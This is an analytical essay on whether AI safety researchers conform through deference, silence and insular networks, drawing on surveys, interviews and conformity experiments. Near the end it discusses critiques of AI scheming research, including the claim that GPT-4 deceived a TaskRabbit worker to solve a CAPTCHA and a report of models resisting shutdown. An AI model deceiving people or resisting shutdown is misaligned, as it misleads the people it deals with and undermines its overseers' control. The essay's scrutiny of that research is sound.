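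The commenter even saw Turner's few days of hesitation over Pope's idea as a success, because Turner had carefully built up credibility and then used some of it on something worthwhile. The commenter worried that readers would take Turner's list of mistakes as advice to do the opposite from the start.

This is a good defence of deferring in the early years. But Turner had agreed that seeking respect was reasonable for a beginner, and complained only that he carried on for too long. The commenter's model implies that deference should fall as skill grows, but a student who never mentions being confused may not find out when to start deferring less. Nanda guesses that if a newcomer questions everything that might be wrong, the expert will be right about 90 per cent of the time and will have missed something the other 10 per cent. On those figures, a newcomer should expect to be mistaken but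 ask anyway, which someone anxious to impress the teacher may not do.

### The pressure to think for oneself

When Nanda entered the field, he felt pressure to be independent. People told him he needed an inside view about AI safety and shouldn't work on something just because cleverer people cared about it. He took this to mean that he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI was a real danger and which agenda was best. He felt it was "low-status" to rely on other people's endorsement. This made him so anxious he almost gave up on the field. He recovered by taking a year for three internships and asking researchers why their work mattered. Then he joined Anthropic without being sure it was the best choice. A community organiser who read his account replied that they too had found it low-status to have no inside view on the causes they prioritised, and had begun to feel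 like an impostor.

If the field rewards independent thinking, newcomers have a reason to appear independent. An easy way to do this is to learn an admired researcher's arguments and present them as their own. Nanda mentions a thought that would encourage this, which is that everyone else seems confident, so they must all have excellent inside views. The graduate in Berkeley who says "I can see why interpretability is the best bet", when the real reason is that their mentor thinks so, may be trying to hide deference that would have been respectable.

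Telling people to think for themselves might help those who defer too much, but those who are hiding their deference would only hide it better. It isn't clear how common hidden deference is. Nanda guessed that perhaps 40 per cent of those trying to build inside views approach it in unhealthy ways, but said that he had heard from a heavily selected group. Some of that 40 per cent may be anxious without having faked anything.

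Nanda also argues that people overrate inside views as a guide to the truth. These views feel truer than they are, since many people find their own compelling and yet disagree with one another. He predicts that a majority vote of five respected alignment researchers would be right more often than the vast majority of people's inside views. He thinks the same is true of adopting all the opinions of one of the five, chosen at random. He hasn't tested this, and nobody can yet check the answers to most of the important questions.

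Rohin Shah objected that Nanda had missed the main reason to have an inside view, which is to do better research. Suppose Alice, an expert, tells Bob that the most valuable topic is probably robustness, meaning how reliably a neural network behaves under unusual conditions. She has a detailed picture of how AI might go wrong and what might prevent it, and "robustness" is only the nearest word for part of that picture. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve a kind of robustness that she didn't mean and that doesn't help.

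Shah gives Bob perhaps a 1 per cent chance of making valuable progress on Alice's topic, and a 50 per cent chance on one he has thought through himself. Alice is more likely to be right about which topic matters more, but Bob should still choose his own unless hers is at least 50 times as valuable, which it probably isn't.

Nanda broadly agreed. He said he had undersold inside views for people who want to lead alignment research, and that he had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building. Neither he nor Shah offered an example of someone who had done excellent independent safety research without an inside view.

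Shah also allowed that if Alice is available to mentor Bob, working on her agenda would probably do more direct good than either of the other options. The case for copying therefore depends heavily on access to the person being copied. A newcomer who chooses interpretability because admired people online favour it does so without that mentoring.

Another of Shah's points is a stronger objection to the apprenticeship defence. Working on a topic teaches a researcher about that topic, but doesn't necessarily teach them how AI might cause a catastrophe or what would prevent one, because nobody can run experiments on systems that don't exist yet. Shah says he formed his own views on those questions mainly by reading and thinking for months. If that is typical, an apprentice could become very good at interpretability without understanding any better why it should be a priority.

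### Similar ideas from similar starting points

People can also reach the same views without copying anyone. In 2022 Wentworth claimed that most newcomers to alignment begin with the same few bad ideas. He guessed that about 75 per cent of those from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another system's internals or finding faults in its plans. Newcomers with a more theoretical background, he said, tend to reinvent schemes in which a machine infers people's wants from their behaviour. Wentworth had started with one of these schemes himself.

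He raised this as a problem for funders, who might hope that backing many newcomers means making many independent bets. It also suggests a mundane explanation for some of the field's uniformity. People who know how to train neural networks will naturally propose training another one, just as people with similar schooling make similar mistakes in an exam.

Wentworth's percentage is an impression, and his newcomers may have read the same essays before he met them, so some of the copying may already have happened. One commenter defended the ideas as reasonable directions, each a whole research topic. If so, some newcomers may agree because they have all noticed that the ideas are sensible.

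The timing of agreement would help show whether it comes from shared backgrounds or from copying mentors. If it comes from shared backgrounds, newcomers should agree most when they arrive, and people trained in machine learning should differ from people with other training. If it comes from copying, newcomers who arrive with different views should move towards the views of whichever mentor they happen to get. Wentworth's account fits the first pattern, since he thinks newcomers start out alike and take about five years to reach plausibly useful work. But he wasn't comparing mentors, and a field could easily show both patterns.

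### Where success is hard to see

This defence depends on prestige going to people who are good at the work. In the 2020 quiz by Brand and colleagues, the three best players happened to be in groups whose members never saw one another's scores. Each got more than 90 per cent of the questions right, but the others copied them only two, three and five times.

Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, varied how much of each other's past accuracy people could see. They put 800 participants in groups of ten and asked them to judge whether a brief display of 80 dots contained more blue or more yellow. After ten rounds alone, participants played 40 more in which they also had to choose a group member to copy. A table showed how often others had copied each member, and how accurate each had been over the last one, three,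 five or ten rounds, depending on the group.

Participants with ten rounds of accuracy to go on gave prestige 0.4 times as much weight as accuracy, while those with one round gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight. But prestige was the worst guide to skill in the one-round groups, where the two were barely related and several poor performers became popular.

Small leads could also grow quickly. In the researchers' model, the influence a person gains from prestige is proportional to P<sup>s</sup>, where P is how often others have copied that person and s is how strongly people respond to differences in P. They estimated s at 2.76, so a person copied twice as often as another would gain nearly seven times as much influence from prestige (2<sup>2.76</sup>). Prestige was as unevenly distributed in the groups that saw one round of accuracy as in those that saw ten, so it would have been impossible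 to tell from the leaders' influence alone which groups were following their most skilful members.

Alignment research looks more like the groups that saw one round. Nanda advises newcomers who defer to someone to ask whether that person would know if they were wrong. He feels freer to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work and moral philosophers get much less feedback. Feedback on an alignment agenda is also slow, and experienced people disagree about whether the field's most common first ideas are mistakes or sensible research directions.

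The field also changes quickly, so prestige can become out of date. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a village of the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, where good hunters still earned respect although hunting had become much less important. Schooling and fluent Spanish brought more influence over village disputes.

Prestige may still be useful to newcomers, who have to start somewhere. Morgan and colleagues point out that it may be a better guide than very poor direct evidence. That justifies choosing a mentor tentatively, but the complaint about agenda imitation is that people become sure of the agendas they copy. To answer this complaint, defenders of copying need to explain how the first people to admire a researcher's judgement about agendas could tell that it was good.

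## The view that people stay silent rather than come to believe

On this view, people in AI safety who go along with a weak claim usually don't come to believe it. A graduate might nod at one over dinner and leave with their beliefs unchanged. People keep doubts and basic questions to themselves because they are afraid of seeming naive, so agreement on an agenda looks wider than it is. Their private judgement may be sound, but they end up with a false idea of what their colleagues think.

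When many people keep their doubts to themselves, the result is pluralistic ignorance. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) give student drinking as an example in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*. Most of the students in a 1993 study were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought other students were. They could see one another drinking but couldn't see that others had misgivings too.

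AI safety would be in the same position only if many researchers doubted an agenda and also underestimated how many of their colleagues doubted it. There is a fair amount of testimony that researchers stay silent, but much less evidence on whether they underestimate their colleagues' doubt, and some of that evidence suggests they don't.

### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves

The anonymised Berkeley accounts, including those of Romeo and Brutus, come from someone who visited in February 2023 to ask about social pressure. The visitor asked people when they had found it hard to voice an opinion, which topics social pressure made hard to think about, what alienated them, and what they thought of the dominant narratives in Berkeley. The visitor held fewer than ten formal interviews and about 30 casual conversations, mostly with people involved in AI alignment to some extent.

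The 23 published vignettes draw on about ten of these people. The interviewer chose some because they might be typical and others because they were surprising, then removed identifying details and condensed the notes into short stories. The interviewer filled some gaps with guesses and relied on the subjects to correct them. Some subjects sent detailed corrections over several rounds, while others barely commented.

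One vignette is about Hamlet, a young AI safety researcher who avoids asking "stupid" questions. He came to Berkeley to find mentors and collaborators, and fears they will dismiss him if they think he is dumb. So he says little, apart from an occasional sophisticated remark. He is mainly hiding ignorance, but a question that sounds stupid can turn out to be a good objection, and he won't find out which of his are if he doesn't ask them.

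Brabantio, who isn't yet established in the field, keeps quiet about AI policy. He feels that giving an opinion would declare his loyalty to a whole cluster of ideas, including some he rejects and some he may never have heard of. He might well agree with his colleagues on the particular policy, so they can't infer from his silence that he doubts it.

Cleon comes closest to doubting how the field chooses its agendas. He suspects that it puts too much weight on legible research, which other people can easily evaluate, and neglects less tangible work that matters more. He isn't sure and would like to discuss it openly, but he seldom raises it because he imagines the other person smirking and saying how interesting it is that he wants less legible research, as if he had something to hide.

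Each vignette has a note on whether its subject still endorsed it at publication, months later. Of the 23 vignettes, subjects endorsed 11 as before, three more strongly and six less strongly, and no longer endorsed the other three. The three that best illustrate the fear of speaking up about work or policy are among the less secure, because Hamlet had weakened his endorsement and Brabantio and Cleon had withdrawn theirs. The notes don't include reasons. Cleon may have decided that the field doesn't overvalue legible research after all, or he may have stopped expecting the smirk.

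People also gave reasons for staying silent other than the fear of seeming naive. Taurus had doubts about a deal between Google and Anthropic but didn't mention them to friends at Anthropic, partly because he might apply for a job there. Seyton avoids criticising other people's alignment research because he expects long, tedious arguments that go nowhere. Othello suspects that a friend's work at an AI company could end civilisation, and finds it unbearably awkward to say so. His vignette is one of three that their subjects later endorsed more strongly, but he is protecting a friendship more than his reputation.

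Fear for one's career isn't always irrational either. Another newcomer to Berkeley, who had moved there to work on LessWrong, kept hearing that people were reluctant to criticise funders, and thought these people overestimated the danger. A commenter had once attributed such worries to social anxiety, but then applied to an organisation committed to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It rejected them immediately because they weren't convinced of that view. The commenter didn't resent this, but concluded that the worries were more justified than they had thought. An organisation can have good reasons to hire people who share its aims, but anyone who hears of such a rejection will still learn to be careful.

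Keeping an idea back can also improve it. Adrian, another subject, develops his ideas by free association and adds citations and arguments before posting them on LessWrong, because he expects readers to dismiss them otherwise. One reader of the vignettes was proud of a community that pushes people to do this. Another called it lying, since the published reasons aren't the ones that led Adrian to the idea. Somebody else pointed out that people sometimes discover that an idea makes no sense when they try to write down an argument for it. Some of the doubts that people in Berkeley keep to themselves would presumably fail this test, but Cleon can't easily test his without talking to anyone.

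The interviews show that some researchers stay silent and give a good idea of how it feels. They can't show how common this silence is, because the interviewer asked for examples of difficulty speaking up and published the ones that stood out.

### What researchers thought their colleagues thought

A survey can test for pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own opinions and then for their guesses about everyone else's. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, ran such a survey in 2024 and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The company recruited about 125 alignment researchers through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, promising to donate $40 for each eligible response. The researchers gave their own ratings of a series of statements on a five-point scale, and later rated the same statements as they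 thought the community would.

The respondents misjudged one another on several subjects. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, but they guessed that their colleagues did. They also guessed that their colleagues saw AI safety and greater AI capability as incompatible goals, but most did not. They were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected one another to be.

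In all three cases, people overestimated how worried or strict their colleagues were. Turner's hesitation over Pope's idea would contribute to this kind of mistake, and if many researchers similarly hesitate to voice their hopes, the field will look gloomier than it is. The same impression could arise without fear, because people who expect AGI very soon have more reason to write about it, so anyone who judges the field by its posts will hear from them disproportionately often.

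The respondents were much better at guessing which agendas their colleagues favoured. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by various ways of correcting or controlling models, then getting AI to solve the problem, and finally theory, and they predicted this order accurately. If interpretability had owed its popularity to researchers who praised it but privately thought little of it, respondents should have rated it lower than they expected others to. This is the most relevant result available on whether silence inflates support for particular agendas, and it counts against that claim.

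Some doubt could still go unspoken. The respondents generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment before AGI, and that existing agendas left many plausible approaches uncovered. A researcher can think that interpretability is the best option available but probably won't be enough. If people at dinner talk only about what to work on next, they may all say they favor interpretability without mentioning their doubts.

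One person who quit the survey halfway doubted the results because the survey was long, AE Studio was little known, and some people might not have answered candidly. This critic expected the respondents to be mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of them had funding for their alignment work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for over a year. The respondents included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This answers the concern about seniority fairly well, but a survey advertised on two forums will still miss researchers who don't read them.

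AE Studio found a bigger gap in a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists. They rated AI risk and other existential risks as less promising causes than global health or animal welfare, but expected the community to put the existential risks first. On the five-point scale, their average guess was 4.43 and their average rating 3.84. AE Studio noticed that funding followed the guesses more closely than the ratings, so people may have assumed that everybody agreed with where the grants went. Some of the gap could also be because the survey was meant for people outside technical alignment but asked them about effective altruists as a whole.

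Neither survey asked whether people had kept quiet. *“Prestige Tax”* (James-Hartree, April 2026) invited junior and mid-level staff at AI safety organisations to answer a four-minute anonymous questionnaire about what they hold back, why, and how much this slows their organisation's work. James-Hartree promised to share the combined answers on the Effective Altruism Forum, but no results seem to have appeared. Any results may overstate the problem, because respondents will have read in the invitation that silence is probably a serious bottleneck, and people who have kept quiet are the most likely to respond.

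### How people can agree without persuading one another

Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, showed mathematically how people with different private views could come to state the same one. Cartwright (2005), in *On the Emergence of Social Conformity*, restates the model. Each person chooses a public position to maximise

g(x − t) + λh(b)

Here t is the speaker's private position and x is the one they state. The function g is highest when the two are equal and falls increasingly fast as they move apart, so a small misstatement lowers it very little and a large one lowers it a lot. Observers hear x, infer a private position b, and grant esteem h(b), which is highest when b matches the norm. The weight λ measures how much the speaker cares about esteem compared with speaking honestly.

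Esteem therefore depends on what observers think the speaker believes, and they allow for people shading their statements towards the norm. A fellow might privately think interpretability is fairly promising, in a group where the norm is to find it very promising. Exaggerating slightly gains the fellow nothing if everybody sees through it. But the fellow can't safely stop, because listeners would still assume some exaggeration and conclude that the fellow thinks less of interpretability than they really do.

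A simple case shows what happens as λ grows. Suppose that g and h both fall with the square of distance. A person whose private position is a distance d from the norm states a position at distance s. Suppose also that everyone near the norm shades in the same proportion, so that s = vd for some fraction v. Observers who know this hear s and infer s/v. The speaker then chooses s to maximise

−(d − s)² − λ(s/v)²

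The best choice satisfies d − s = λs/v². Substituting s = vd gives v(1 − v) = λ.

If λ is 0.16, v can be 0.8, meaning everyone states a position 80 per cent as far from the norm as their real one. Everyone else corrects for this, so nobody is deceived. But v(1 − v) is never greater than ¼, so if λ is above ¼, no fraction works. As people state positions closer to the norm, any remaining difference implies a larger real one, which makes them move closer still. This stops only when everyone close enough to the norm states exactly the norm.

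At that point, observers learn only that the speaker's private view lies in a range around the norm, and they give everyone in the range the same esteem. Someone who deviates slightly loses much of that esteem, because observers assume their view lies at the edge of the range. So the fellow who finds interpretability fairly promising says "very promising", like everyone else. The exact threshold of ¼ depends on the squares, but Bernheim's general result follows the same pattern. People don't conform when they care little about status, and many of them follow a rigid shared standard when they care enough.

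People in the model learn nothing from each other about whether the norm is right. Each person keeps the private view they started with, and approval alone produces the agreement. In social psychology's terms, this is normative influence without informational influence.

People whose views are far from the norm still voice disagreement, because pretending to agree would hurt too much. The presence of many outspoken critics in AI safety therefore doesn't show that people with milder doubts are speaking freely. This depends on the shape of g, however. Other economists have shown that if a small lie already hurts and a larger one hurts only a little more, those furthest from the norm are the ones who conform. The harshest sceptics would then be the ones hiding their views. Nobody has measured which shape describes AI safety researchers, or how large their λ is.

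Cartwright extended the model to ask how conformity starts. If a tiny share of a population begins to conform and judge others by the norm, conformity can spread to everyone, even if they would all have been happier without it. People with mild disagreements join first because they give up little. Conformity is less likely to spread when people can't tell which position will become the norm. If so, a group with several competing agendas should put less pressure on its members than a group with an obvious favourite.

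### What five endorsements are worth

Silence matters to listeners because they use other people's opinions as evidence. Suppose that someone who privately believes in an agenda endorses it in public with probability 0.95. A doubter endorses it with probability 0.10 without pressure, perhaps out of politeness, and 0.70 under pressure. Suppose also that researchers always privately believe in the agenda if it is good and doubt it if it isn't. These numbers are invented, and the last assumption is far too generous.

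Suppose a researcher who believes in an agenda endorses it with probability 0.95, and one who doubts it does so with probability 0.10 without pressure and 0.70 under pressure. A listener who hears an endorsement should multiply the odds that the agenda is good by the believer's probability divided by the doubter's, which is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 without pressure and 0.95/0.70 = 1.36 with it. The listener should multiply by the same factor again for each further independent endorsement.

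| What the listener hears | Change in the odds without pressure | Change in the odds with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| One endorsement | multiplied by 9.5 | multiplied by 1.36 |
| Five independent endorsements | multiplied by about 77,000 | multiplied by 4.6 |
| One refusal to endorse | divided by 18 | divided by 6 |

A newcomer who starts out giving the agenda a 10 per cent chance of being good should be almost certain of it after five endorsements made without pressure. If the endorsements were made under pressure, the estimate should rise only to about 34 per cent. A newcomer who doesn't know about the pressure will end up almost certain anyway. They would then be more confident than the evidence justifies, even though they had no wish for status and were only trying to learn from colleagues, and Nanda's sensible apprentice runs the same risk.

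A newcomer who knows about the pressure to conform should discount what they hear. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017) model this in *From Extreme to Mainstream*. In their model, speakers may lie to pander to the popular view, so listeners infer less from what they say. Sincere believers then lose out because listeners can't tell their praise from politeness.

Pressure destroys much less information if researchers' private beliefs are a poor guide to merit, because those beliefs carry less to begin with. Suppose that researchers believe in a good agenda 70 per cent of the time and in a bad one 30 per cent of the time. Five endorsements then multiply the odds that an agenda is good by about 29 without pressure and by 1.8 with it, so pressure still removes most of the information. Honest conversation wouldn't show how well researchers' private beliefs track merit in a field with such slow feedback.

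The last row of the table shows that, under pressure, one refusal divides the odds by 6, which more than cancels the factor of 4.6 from five endorsements. One open doubter therefore gives a listener more evidence than five supporters, and a group that makes life hard for doubters loses a lot of information.

### Enforcing a norm one doubts

Willer and colleagues used the term *false enforcement* for the public enforcement of a norm that the enforcer doesn't privately endorse. They thought that someone who has gone along with a view for approval may worry that others can tell, and may criticise dissenters to look sincere. In Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, the pretence collapses when a child laughs at the naked emperor, but they thought that real groups might turn on the child.

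To test the idea, the researchers gave students three cups of non-alcoholic wine. The first two held the same wine, and the third held that wine with vinegar added. Each student saw ratings on a computer that the researchers had made up and attributed to five other tasters. Four of these tasters rated the first wine highly and the second very badly, below even the vinegary one. The student then gave a rating, after which the last taster dissented and rated the first two wines equally.

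Of the 51 students with usable answers, 27 went along with the group at least far enough to rate the second wine below the identical first one. The students then graded one another's tasting ability. Those who had gone along graded the dissenter below the other conformists when the grades were public, but above them when the grades were private. Students who hadn't gone along favoured the dissenter either way.

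The researchers repeated the experiment with 76 students and a deliberately unintelligible essay, which they attributed to a distinguished Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 (A counts as 4 and B as 3), while those who had seen four other people praise it gave it 2.73 in public. Those who praised it also marked down a critic of the essay in public, but in private they gave the critic about the same marks as everyone else.

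Enforcement also made a person's praise seem more sincere. In a third study, 45 students read about a person who had praised the nonsensical essay in a group discussion and then graded two other members. Some read that this person had given a fellow admirer 8 out of 10 and a critic 3, and others read that both had received 5. When asked to guess how highly the person had privately rated the essay, the students guessed 7.73 out of 10 on average if the person had marked the critic down, and 6.31 if not.

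If AI safety researchers behave like this, the person at dinner who is quickest to correct a sceptical visitor might be hiding their own doubts. Other guests would take the correction as a sign of conviction and become more careful about what they say. The group would then look more united than it did before the visitor spoke.

There are good reasons not to assume this happens. The students were strangers who faced no consequences for giving bad marks, and the researchers inferred their private beliefs from anonymous marks instead of asking about them. Willer and colleagues couldn't rule out that, outside a laboratory, enforcing a norm changes what the enforcer believes. The effect also seems to need real uncertainty. In a pilot with 18 people, the other tasters praised the vinegary wine over the good one, and the participants disagreed with them. AI safety agendas easily meet the uncertainty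 condition, since nobody knows for certain which ones will work.

In the Berkeley interviews, Aaron, who used to organise an effective altruism group, comes closest to an example. He backed some of the movement's views out of tribal loyalty without fully understanding them, and subtly pressured members to do the same. But he trusted the people behind those views at the time, so he wasn't hiding doubts. He also no longer endorses his vignette.

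### Criticising OpenAI

Ngo has admitted to something closer to enforcing silence. In *What just happened?* (2026), his retrospective on alignment researchers' work for AI companies, he argues that the field failed to object because people were extremely afraid of publicly criticising the powerful. While writing it, he reread a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few from before ChatGPT that discussed criticising AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it, which on LessWrong counts for more than an ordinary downvote. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and says he was horrified to be reminded how "sycophantic" he had been.

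Ngo admits under his own name to a particular act of suppression, which researchers rarely do. But his account doesn't fit the fear of seeming naive very well. He was afraid that criticism would harm the community's relations with a company. LessWrong doesn't show who cast a vote, so he couldn't have impressed anyone by voting, whereas Willer's students punished the dissenter only when others could see. Ngo also doesn't say that he privately agreed with Shimi. He may have sincerely thought the post harmful and only later come to see that opinion as cowardly.

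Ngo also gives an example of how silence can look like support. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI while Dario Amodei was leading its push to build larger language models. Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed this strategy internally, but he can't find any public criticism by Christiano from that time. Other people then took Christiano's reputation for careful thinking about alignment as evidence for OpenAI's approach. Ngo grants that people normally don't criticise their employers in public. Still, if Ngo is right about Christiano's private view, outsiders made the mistake in the worked example by treating a silence that had other causes as an endorsement.

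### When slowing down AI was hardly discussed

If people hide their doubts, a view that hardly anyone defends can quickly become respectable once a few people speak up. The idea of deliberately slowing down AI looks like an example. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly "dismissed and ignored" the idea, and she agreed with another writer that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She was describing her own part of the field and allowed that others might have had different experiences.

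She describes an attitude close to calling the idea naive, though she doesn't report anyone saying so outright. In her mock dialogue, people who hope to build a godlike, perfectly good AI reject the idea of stopping dangerous AI because they think it would be delusional to try to coordinate that many people. She found this odd in a community so willing to take on enormous technical problems.

Some of the reluctance was about how the field would look. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, who expected that an attempt to slow research through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". She also suspected that people who appreciate technology find it painful to be even superficially on the side of the Luddites. But she had also heard plenty of substantive objections. A slowdown might hand the lead to less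 careful developers or other countries, or might only delay AI until progress resumed more suddenly and dangerously. People with these objections disagreed with a slowdown rather than silently supporting it.

By 2024, more than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and people in the field now argue about it openly. Part of this change could be explained by researchers voicing a view they had previously kept to themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that norms against stating a view can break down quickly when new information becomes public. In their experiments, Donald Trump's rise and election victory made people more willing to express xenophobic views in public. A widely read essay or an open letter could similarly show researchers who already favoured a slowdown that others agreed with them, and so make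 them more willing to say so.

Researchers may also have changed their minds. ChatGPT came out three weeks before Grace's essay, and the rapid progress that followed gave people new reasons to want more time. Grace had the impression that people moved towards her position as she argued with them, which suggests that she was persuading them rather than getting them to admit a view they already held.

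People could have changed their minds first and then stayed silent about it. In *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) studied groups in which an unpopular opinion gradually became the private opinion of the majority. Members of the new majority could go on conforming to the old view, and in an earlier version of the study, *Living a Lie* (2018), Duffy and Lafky point to the fact that these members were unaware of one another. Alignment researchers might likewise have warmed to a slowdown one at a time and kept quiet until they noticed how many others had also warmed to it.

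Separating these explanations would require anonymous answers from before researchers discussed a slowdown openly. If a majority of alignment researchers already wanted one in 2021, they were hiding it. If only a tenth did, most of the later supporters changed their minds. AE Studio asked researchers about a slowdown in 2024, when supporting one no longer took much courage.

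## The view that shared offices, workshops and closed networks create the pressure

On this view, researchers conform because their colleagues, friends and funders overlap. Most people who argue with a colleague have friends outside the dispute, but a researcher in Berkeley who thinks a popular agenda is worthless may work beside the people pursuing it, live with one of them, and hope for a grant from someone who goes to the same parties. They could lose friends and funding by disagreeing, so even people who care little about status become careful. In Bernheim's model, a setting like this would raise λ, the weight people give to esteem, because one group's esteem now brings work, money and company.

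### Who is connected to whom

Transformer's article on insularity describes some of the connections between people and organisations in the field. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has hired former Coefficient staff, and its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

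People in the field told Transformer that their colleagues generally handle these ties in good faith, and academics often date one another too. The article argues that people in such a close network can still mistake groupthink for truth and let a few ideas dominate. It gives much better evidence for the ties than for their effect on people's beliefs. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, another example of the overlap, but Transformer still published the criticism.

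Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe a wider network. They call AI safety an *epistemic community*, a group with clearly defined shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and argue that its recruitment and research reinforce each other. They studied web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read a forecast on a forum, get career advice from people who believe it, and then enter a competition whose judges believe it too.

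Their own example is an imagined computer science student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates online and takes a job building language models. The student eventually realises that one community has shaped all these decisions. This student never visits a hub, so if the example is typical, closing the offices wouldn't remove the influence. The student was also worried about the ethics of AI, and looking for like-minded people, before joining the group.

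Shazeda Ahmed, the lead author, is a critic of the field who thinks policymakers lose time on speculative risks. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), published in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described the community as tight-knit and well placed to gain influence. But Ahmed also kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who said they really liked the community, though they didn't agree with all the ideas. This counts a little against the idea that belonging requires belief, although these people may have been more guarded with their friends than with Ahmed.

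### What insiders meant by insular

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the research organisation FAR.AI, shows how some insiders see the problem. It draws on interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose them partly for variety of opinion, background and seniority, and partly because they were easy to track down. All took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. The interviewer asked everyone roughly the same questions, including whether the field had made any big mistakes.

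Eight said the field was too insular, and four said people in it don't think enough for themselves. The interviewer counted only people who raised a point, so the number who agreed with it may be higher.

Most of the complaints about insularity were about how the field treats outsiders. Interviewees wanted it to cooperate with people working on AI ethics, publish in academic journals, learn from social scientists, or drop off-putting jargon. The field could fail to do these things without putting any pressure on its own members. The complaint about independent thought is more relevant, but it was about deference to a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom, which Turner called "hero worship". Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without realising it, and Filan thought people were too quick to look for the "community-approved way" of doing things. People can do all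 of this without sharing an office, since they can follow the leaders' work online.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things as they did. If she is right, much of the agreement within the group comes from how its members are chosen.

Two of the interviewees, Adam Gleave and David Krueger, are also among Transformer's sources. FAR.AI, which Gleave founded, had its main office in the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley until they closed in March 2023. The complaint that the field is a small circle therefore comes partly from people inside it, and the sources don't all confirm it independently.

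### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". By 1978 many linguists and primatologists thought a breakthrough was close. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to take his own chimpanzee, Nim, to Africa as an interpreter, recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting the signs without knowing it. After he published, funding for the research collapsed.

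Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, was repeating these mistakes. They said that many claims relied on anecdotes, that studies often lacked control conditions or a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that researchers exaggerated their findings. For example, people often repeat that GPT-4 deceived a worker from the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, but less often mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

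Summerfield and colleagues also offered a social explanation. They said that a small set of overlapping authors from a tight-knit community had written most of the papers, and that this community had argued very powerful AI could arrive soon, which created a constant risk of bias and groupthink. They added that they wanted better evidence because they took the danger from AI seriously.

Summerfield and colleagues show that the papers share authors and that some claims went beyond the data, but not that the shared authorship caused the exaggeration. Their historical example suggests other causes too. The ape researchers ran separate projects, and Summerfield and colleagues attribute the researchers' failure to hype, attachment to the animals, hopes of fame, careless methods and, perhaps most importantly, the lack of an adequate theory. An enthusiast who ran one of the projects exposed the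 error.

A researcher who had helped start this line of work welcomed the criticism in a public reply. The researcher accepted that studies of how often models misbehave need good controls, but defended single examples as proof that a failure can happen. One violation is enough to disprove a claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also defended words such as "beliefs" and "desires" as the best description of the characters that models play. The reply didn't mention groupthink, but this willingness to accept criticism is some evidence against it.

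Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, have since asked for stronger evidence across research that describes AI failures in human terms. They note that the field is new and hasn't settled its theory or standards, which could explain uneven work even without social pressure. They also cite a study in which Nanda and a co-author re-examined a report of models resisting shutdown and traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Nanda is part of the network, so at least this correction came from within it.

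### The closure of the Lightcone Offices

Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened its workspace in Berkeley in August 2021. More than 100 people eventually had roughly permanent access, and an estimated 500 to 600 used it, including guests and partygoers. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) gives the reasons they had told tenants for closing it, and the social environment was only part of the explanation. Oliver Habryka had lost confidence that the surrounding community was good for the world, especially after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the community's major donors.

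Habryka wrote that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley. Many said they had better ideas away from it, although he didn't know whether their work showed this. He thought people there could hardly consider some of the most promising plans, including slowing AI down. He wrote this two months before Grace's essay on the subject. Several influential people who hadn't posted a counterargument had asked him to delete posts or threaten their authors, including over criticism of OpenAI. Even Habryka, who had founded the offices, worried about being left out of some inner circle. He also gave in to pressure to keep out interesting but socially awkward people, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

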